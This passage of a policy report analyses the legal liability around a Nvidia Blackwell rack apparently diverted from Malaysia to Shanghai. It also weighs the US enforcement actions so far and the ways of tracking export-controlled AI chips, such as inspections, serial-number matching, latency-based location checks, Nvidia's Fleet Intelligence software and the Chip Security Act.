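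Malaysian law might cover conduct that American law does not. Malaysia's permit requirement, introduced on July 14, 2025, covers transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports, so a company could not avoid it by leaving the rack in a port warehouse between ships. The requirement applies to high-performance AI chips "of US origin", and a defense lawyer might argue that a chip made in Taiwan is Taiwanese. The ministry obviously had Nvidia's chips in mind, but that argument is untested. No permit for this rack has become public.

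Whoever arranged to move the hardware into China has the clearest liability, but their identity is unknown. Taking the rack apart would not have removed that liability, because each tray of chips is itself a controlled computer. A freight company that believed a false label has a good defense to a criminal charge, but might still be fined.

Shuoyao's liability depends on how it got the rack. If it ordered the rack from abroad for delivery to Shanghai, prosecutors could charge it with conspiracy or with causing the illegal shipment. If it bought the rack from a dealer in China, it would still face General Prohibition Ten. The pledge did not move the rack, but buying, keeping or using it is enough for a violation if Shuoyao knew about an earlier one. The restriction on Blackwell chips has been news in China for years, so a company in the trade would have difficulty claiming ignorance. It would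 need evidence such as a forged license from the seller.

The same reasoning applies to Kezhan, though the evidence that the GB200 server was ever there is weaker. Having a Japanese parent does not exempt Kezhan, because a server needs a license to enter China no matter who owns the company receiving it. The Tokyo company could probably have bought Blackwell hardware for use in Japan without a license, as long as it has no Chinese parent of its own, but sending a server on to Shanghai would be a reexport and would need one. No public evidence shows that the Tokyo company bought or sent anything. Kezhan's H200 servers raise the same licensing problem if they arrived before Washington began approving such sales.

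General Prohibition Ten covers financing, so it can apply to the lenders. The filing for Shuoyao's loan identifies the exact model, so Shanghai Innovation Bank knew what it was lending against. The loan file might show whether the bank also knew that someone had imported the rack illegally. If Shuoyao doesn't repay, the bank would need an American license to sell the rack to a new user, because that sale is an in-country transfer.

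Nvidia can lawfully sell chips to a Taiwanese manufacturer. It would be liable for this rack only if it knew, or avoided learning, that Gigabyte's customer would divert the rack. Evidence that Nvidia ignored warnings about Megaspeed would be relevant to Megaspeed's orders, but would not prove what the company knew about Gigabyte's customer.

### Chinese law

Press accounts of the chip trade often say that buying and using restricted American chips is legal in China, which is right about the purchase. American export rules are not part of Chinese law, and rules that Beijing adopted in 2021 allow it to order companies not to comply with foreign restrictions it considers unjustified. Shuoyao's lender listed the rack in an official register under its real model name, which it probably would not have done if it expected trouble from the Chinese authorities.

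Most owners of the chips in China hold them legally, but whoever imported the rack may have broken Chinese law. China charges 13% value-added tax on imports, or about 3.6 million yuan on a $4 million rack. Evading 100,000 yuan in import taxes is enough for a smuggling charge. An importer who declared the rack as cheap storage equipment to get it past inspectors would probably have evaded far more than that.

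Chinese law also makes an American case harder to prove. Under a 2018 statute, people and companies in China may not give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without the government's approval. The restriction covers Shuoyao's purchase contract and the bank's loan file.

### The investigation of Megaspeed

The official American investigation closest to the rack concerns Megaspeed, and it began about a year before Gigabyte's shipment. The Commerce and Justice Departments set out its history in a joint statement, published by the Department of Justice (2026) on November 17:

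- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
- After that, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

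The Commerce and Justice departments published the progress of their Megaspeed investigation partly to rebut press reports. According to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the New York Times and Bloomberg had reported that Commerce's work stopped after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior official. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, reports that Commerce officials replied that the department's leaders had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department.

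The joint statement does not settle this, because it omits the date of the handover and what Commerce did afterwards. Agencies often hold back a civil inquiry while prosecutors build a criminal case, so Commerce could have paused for that reason, and Teter could also have called. The departments did not mention charges against Megaspeed, though they counted 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

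Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed and talking with the Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Singaporean prosecutors can bring fraud charges without proving a breach of American rules. In an unrelated case in February 2025, they charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. A similar charge could apply to a buyer who gave Gigabyte false assurances, if any of the deal took place in Singapore.

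None of these authorities has said that it is investigating the Shanghai rack.

### The blacklisting

On November 23, 2026, four days before Bloomberg's report, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The listing took effect that day, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Four of the seven have Megaspeed's name or are known subsidiaries: Megaspeed International in Singapore, Megaspeed (Thailand), PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix. The others are MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. CNBC, citing Reuters, identified Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision.

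BIS said it blacklisted the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had happened, and it named no chips or sites. A committee from several departments makes these decisions without a trial, on much less proof than a prosecutor would need. The blacklisting therefore does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

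Anyone who wants to send a listed company any item covered by US export rules now needs a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also binds foreign companies such as Gigabyte when they sell covered goods, although Bonifacic (2026), in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, describes it as a limit on American sellers. The requirement does not make earlier sales illegal.

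Neither Shuoyao nor Kezhan is among the seven. A rule that would extend such listings to the affiliates of listed companies is on hold until January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Until then, Shuoyao would not automatically share the blacklisting even if it proved to belong to Megaspeed, but it needs a license for Blackwell chips whether or not it is blacklisted.

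Within a day of the listing, Malaysia's government prepared a warning to data center operators (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh, 2026) described the warning as urging operators to cut ties with the seven companies. This too came before anyone had publicly connected the Shanghai rack with Malaysia.

### The November rule on Southeast Asia and remote access

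Another measure took effect on November 19, eight days before Bloomberg's report. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries.

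This rule would have changed the rack's legal position at two points. If Gigabyte made the same shipment today, it would need an American license unless the customer was American, and BIS would see the customer's name in advance. A first resale inside Malaysia, which may have been legal in late 2025, would need another license. The rule doesn't apply to shipments that had already arrived, and it doesn't change the law on the last leg, into China.

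The other half of the rule covers Chinese companies that use chips abroad over the internet without smuggling them. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance at one data center or across several linked ones. That is 200 Blackwell Ultra chips, fewer than three GB300 racks, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide this service have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS will review applications case by case and exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

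Southeast Asian companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers could easily exceed the threshold. Tan's article cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. BIS claims in the rule that some earlier such arrangements were already illegal, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

Making remote access harder could also make smuggling more attractive, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Johor has more reason to pay Shenzhen prices for a rack in China.

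### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang for three hours about export controls. He said he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that advanced chips were smuggled to China. According to Newsweek, he repeated that Nvidia had complied with the law, and he pointed to a complicated supply chain.

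Now that Nvidia's chief executive has admitted to the Senate that smuggling is real, the company will find it harder in future cases to explain why it ignored signs of smuggling in a particular order.

Senators from both parties were hostile to Jensen Huang. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That is a political accusation, and no court or agency has made such a finding.

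A Justice Department official has said that the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that there was "absolutely" none (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). How much weight these statements deserve depends on how thoroughly the department investigated. Three people told Reuters that it had not formally investigated Jensen Huang before President Trump declared him exonerated, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). When a reporter asked on November 24 whether the department had investigated Jensen Huang, Blanche replied, "For what?" (Gooding, *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*, 2026).

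David Laufman, who used to handle export control cases at the department, called the absence of a criminal investigation into Nvidia "just bizarre" in Raw Story's *'Are you kidding me?' DOJ's 'bizarre' inaction on massive scandal* (2026). Laufman has no access to the current files, so his comment is an informed opinion about what prosecutors would normally do. Blanche has not ruled out charges. According to Ma's *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (2026), he also said that anyone at Nvidia who turns out to have committed a crime will be charged.

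The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on December 17. Nvidia's records could show what it knew about Gigabyte's customers, but they are unlikely to identify who sold the rack to Shuoyao, since that sale was probably between companies that never dealt with Nvidia.

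## Checks that would show sooner where a rack is

Gigabyte shipped the rack in late 2025, and the first public sign of it in Shanghai was a loan filing about a year later. Several checks might have shortened that gap. Some rely on the honesty of whoever has the rack, while others measure something that is hard to fake.

### Written assurances

In an end-user assurance, a buyer states in writing who will use the equipment and where, and promises not to pass it on to a forbidden destination. The seller needs little more than a form and some background checks. Gigabyte says its Malaysian customer gave such an assurance, so this check was already in place for the Shanghai rack and evidently did not keep the rack in Malaysia.

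A buyer who plans to divert a rack will sign the form as readily as an honest one, and an honest buyer may later lose control of the rack, for example by going bankrupt. The signed form doesn't alert anyone that the rack has moved, though once something has gone wrong, it is useful as evidence against the buyer and as grounds to stop supplying them.

A seller could make the promise more useful by asking for it repeatedly. If the customer had been required to report the rack's serial number and address every three months, with a recent photograph, it would have had to admit the loss or lie again by the spring of 2026. C4ADS recommends more generally that companies treat compliance as a continuing obligation and check on users after the sale.

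### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a data center and compare the serial numbers on its machines with the seller's records. In the best-known case, Megaspeed says that the 2025 visits by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network. Nvidia also rejects the diversion claims.

Megaspeed's statement, as China Money Network relays it, doesn't include how many chips the inspectors counted or how many they should have found. Without both numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the inspectors accounted for every machine or only walked through a few halls of servers. BIS, one of the three inspectors, later blacklisted Megaspeed anyway.

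Carefully inspecting a random sample of racks can give good evidence against large-scale smuggling, but it can easily miss one missing rack. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion, which would buy about 1,150 GB300 racks at $4 million each. Suppose a company had that many, and inspectors picked 60 serial numbers at random and asked to see each rack. If 5% of the racks were missing, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only one rack were missing, they would have about a 5% chance of finding the gap.

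The inspectors also have to choose the racks themselves and read the serial numbers. If they only count racks, a company with two sites could move the same ones from one site to the other between visits.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspection, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but this argument doesn't require any. A company can also move equipment after the inspectors leave, as smugglers reportedly did in the DeepSeek case that Bloomberg relayed.

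A visit would have caught the Shanghai rack only if someone had gone to Gigabyte's customer after the rack left. The trip would have cost very little compared with a $4 million rack, but inspectors can't visit every server buyer, and a customer with one sample machine would not have been a priority. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after shipment, but it sells to manufacturers such as Gigabyte, so it first has to find out who their customers are.

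US officials can't simply inspect the Yangtze River Delta Project instead, because they would need Beijing's permission.

### Matching serial numbers

Manufacturers could routinely look up serial numbers, as Bloomberg did for the Shanghai rack. Each would keep a list of its restricted machines and the countries they were sold into, then compare it with warranty claims, repair requests, software support accounts and loan records. If a machine turned up in the wrong country, the manufacturer would call the original buyer.

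Matching these records is cheap because manufacturers already have most of them. The main difficulty is that someone with a smuggled rack has good reason to avoid the manufacturer, and can pay an independent repair shop and do without the warranty. Matching works best against owners who don't know their machine was smuggled, or who need a spare part badly enough to risk contacting the manufacturer.

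One advantage of loan records is that lenders want accurate serial numbers, even if borrowers would prefer to stay unnoticed. But outsiders can search the Chinese register only by company name. Gigabyte would therefore have needed to suspect Shanghai Shuoyao already or get China's central bank to run the search, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce American export controls.

Even perfect access would have made little difference for this rack. Shuoyao's documents date from November 2026 and Bloomberg published on November 27, so automatic matching could have saved less than four weeks. Shanghai Kezhan's filing is about a year older, but it could not have been matched without a known serial number.

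Investigators can also look for restricted chips by name in customs data and government purchasing records. C4ADS did this for its report of September 2026 and found two sets of cases:

- In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million.

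The average diverted shipment was worth only $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip Hopper server, and all 50 together were worth slightly less than the $14 million that Shuoyao borrowed. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records, and its government records cover only about six months.

Smugglers have good reason to leave the chip's name out of shipping records. A search for Nvidia chips would miss Kezhan's $11 million shipment of supposed storage enclosures. If it contained AI servers, which nobody has shown, the search would miss a shipment worth nearly as much as all 50 in the C4ADS count combined. The universities' chips were also hard to spot because they were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts and supplied by companies without the usual credentials.

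Open records are therefore useful for finding routes and names to investigate, but not for reliably estimating how much hardware has reached China.

### How location verification works

Location verification uses the time a message takes to travel. A basic version has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
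3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, and sends the result back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature identifies the chip. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare a signed reply in advance. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no message can travel faster than light.

Light covers about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

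maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Kuala Lumpur is about 3,750 kilometers from Shanghai in a straight line, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 37.5 milliseconds to reply over fiber to a server there. The table shows what different delays, measured from a server in Kuala Lumpur, would indicate about a chip's location.

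| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Only on the southern island of Hainan |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes, for example in Shenzhen, but not in Shanghai |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes, including in Shanghai |

Radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light travels through fiber, so someone who built a special radio link could reply from farther away. With such a link, a 10-millisecond round trip limits the distance to 1,500 kilometers, which still rules out China.

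A fast reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because the area within 1,000 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur also includes Singapore and much of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. It leaves out the Malaysian state of Sabah, on Borneo, so an honest customer there would need a closer server. A government that wanted to know the country would have to set up several servers and compare the delays.

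A slow reply shows even less about where the chip is, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign the number. A chip in Johor, about 300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, could take 40 milliseconds to reply on a bad connection. The owner can also add a delay on purpose to make the chip appear farther away than it is, but can't make it appear closer.

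This makes the method much better at confirming a permitted location than at finding a smuggled chip. A server in Taipei, about 700 kilometers from Shanghai, could in principle receive a reply fast enough to rule out Malaysia. But anyone with a smuggled rack could delay the reply or disconnect the rack from the internet. A practical rule would require a prompt reply from the approved area and treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

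Leaving a computer in Malaysia to relay messages to Shanghai would not fool the server, because the random number would still have to travel to the real chip and back. To defeat the check, a smuggler would need to copy the secret key out of the chip and have another machine in Malaysia sign with it. Good hardware makes that difficult. The GB300 NVL72 has 72 AI chips, so the smuggler would have to copy 72 keys if each chip was checked separately.

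A missed reply can also have an innocent cause. Owners switch machines off for repairs, and some keep sensitive systems off the internet, so a person has to follow up on each one. The messages themselves are tiny, and this follow-up is probably the system's largest cost.

Weekly checks would very likely have exposed the Shanghai rack's disappearance within weeks. But the customer may have sent the rack onward in its crate without ever connecting it, and checking only for chips that had stopped responding would have missed that. The seller would also have to set a deadline for the first response after delivery.

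These checks would have shown that the rack was no longer responding from Malaysia, though not that it had gone to Shanghai. Gigabyte could then have asked its customer about the rack before sending the further small shipments, or at least while the evidence was still recent.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor chips across their data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). At the time, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates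 location from server data and communication delays.

On November 30, 2026, three days after Bloomberg's report on the Shanghai site, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia said customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software is free and open source, and can also check a chip's integrity cryptographically, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

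Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, the equivalent of about 1,400 GB300 racks. That is enough to show that the software works at scale, but it is only a small part of what Nvidia has sold.

Nobody has said publicly whether Gigabyte's customer was a neocloud, so the requirement might not have applied to the Shanghai rack. A trading company or a manufacturer could have ordered the same sample. The customer also runs the software, so the software's effectiveness depends heavily on how Nvidia responds when a customer turns it off. If Nvidia stopped supplying that customer, a large buyer would have good reason to keep the software running, but a company set up to buy one rack and disappear would not.

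### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

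Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written statements by companies and signals from the chips as possible methods under the bill, and calls the signals the toughest option. Rehman notes that Commerce would choose among them and that one would be enough, so the bill doesn't require location signals. If Commerce chose written statements, the law could require little more than the kind of promise Gigabyte already had.

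The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in private technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about Foster's account. Whatever Nvidia's staff told Foster, Fleet Intelligence is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking may be infeasible.

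Nvidia also argued in 2025 that a "kill switch" or hidden access built into its chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown but a weaker one to location checks, since a chip can sign a random number without accepting any commands. A location system's records would still show where a company keeps its computers, which many lawful customers would prefer to keep private, and badly written software could introduce security weaknesses.

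The bill's prospects improved after the Alice Huang affair. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly supported the measures until December 3, when Politico reported his endorsement, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes.

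Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

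The ban would change little for a rack like Shuoyao's, since the government already does not license Blackwell exports to China. The tracking requirement would matter more, but Commerce could wait until late 2027 to impose it if the final law keeps the one-year deadline and passes in December 2026. Racks that have left their approved countries by then would be very hard to bring into the tracking system.

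### Limiting supply

Nvidia can also sell fewer racks to risky customers. For example, it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. More recently, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

The revenue rule mainly targets companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. Nvidia can check it against a company's accounts, which takes little effort if the accounts are accurate. But a cloud company could comply and still do almost half its business with China, and a smuggler who sells racks through another company need not report any Chinese revenue. It is not known whether Gigabyte's customer had Chinese revenue, so the rule may or may not have blocked the sale.

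Stopping shipments to all of Southeast Asia would have kept this rack from being shipped directly to Malaysia. It would also cut off every lawful buyer in the region, and smugglers could route shipments through other countries. C4ADS had already found diverted shipments passing through India. Scarcity would also raise prices in China further, increasing the profit on each rack that got through.

The milder government rules already burden lawful buyers. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He still supported extra safeguards against smugglers, and said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its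 customers get approval.
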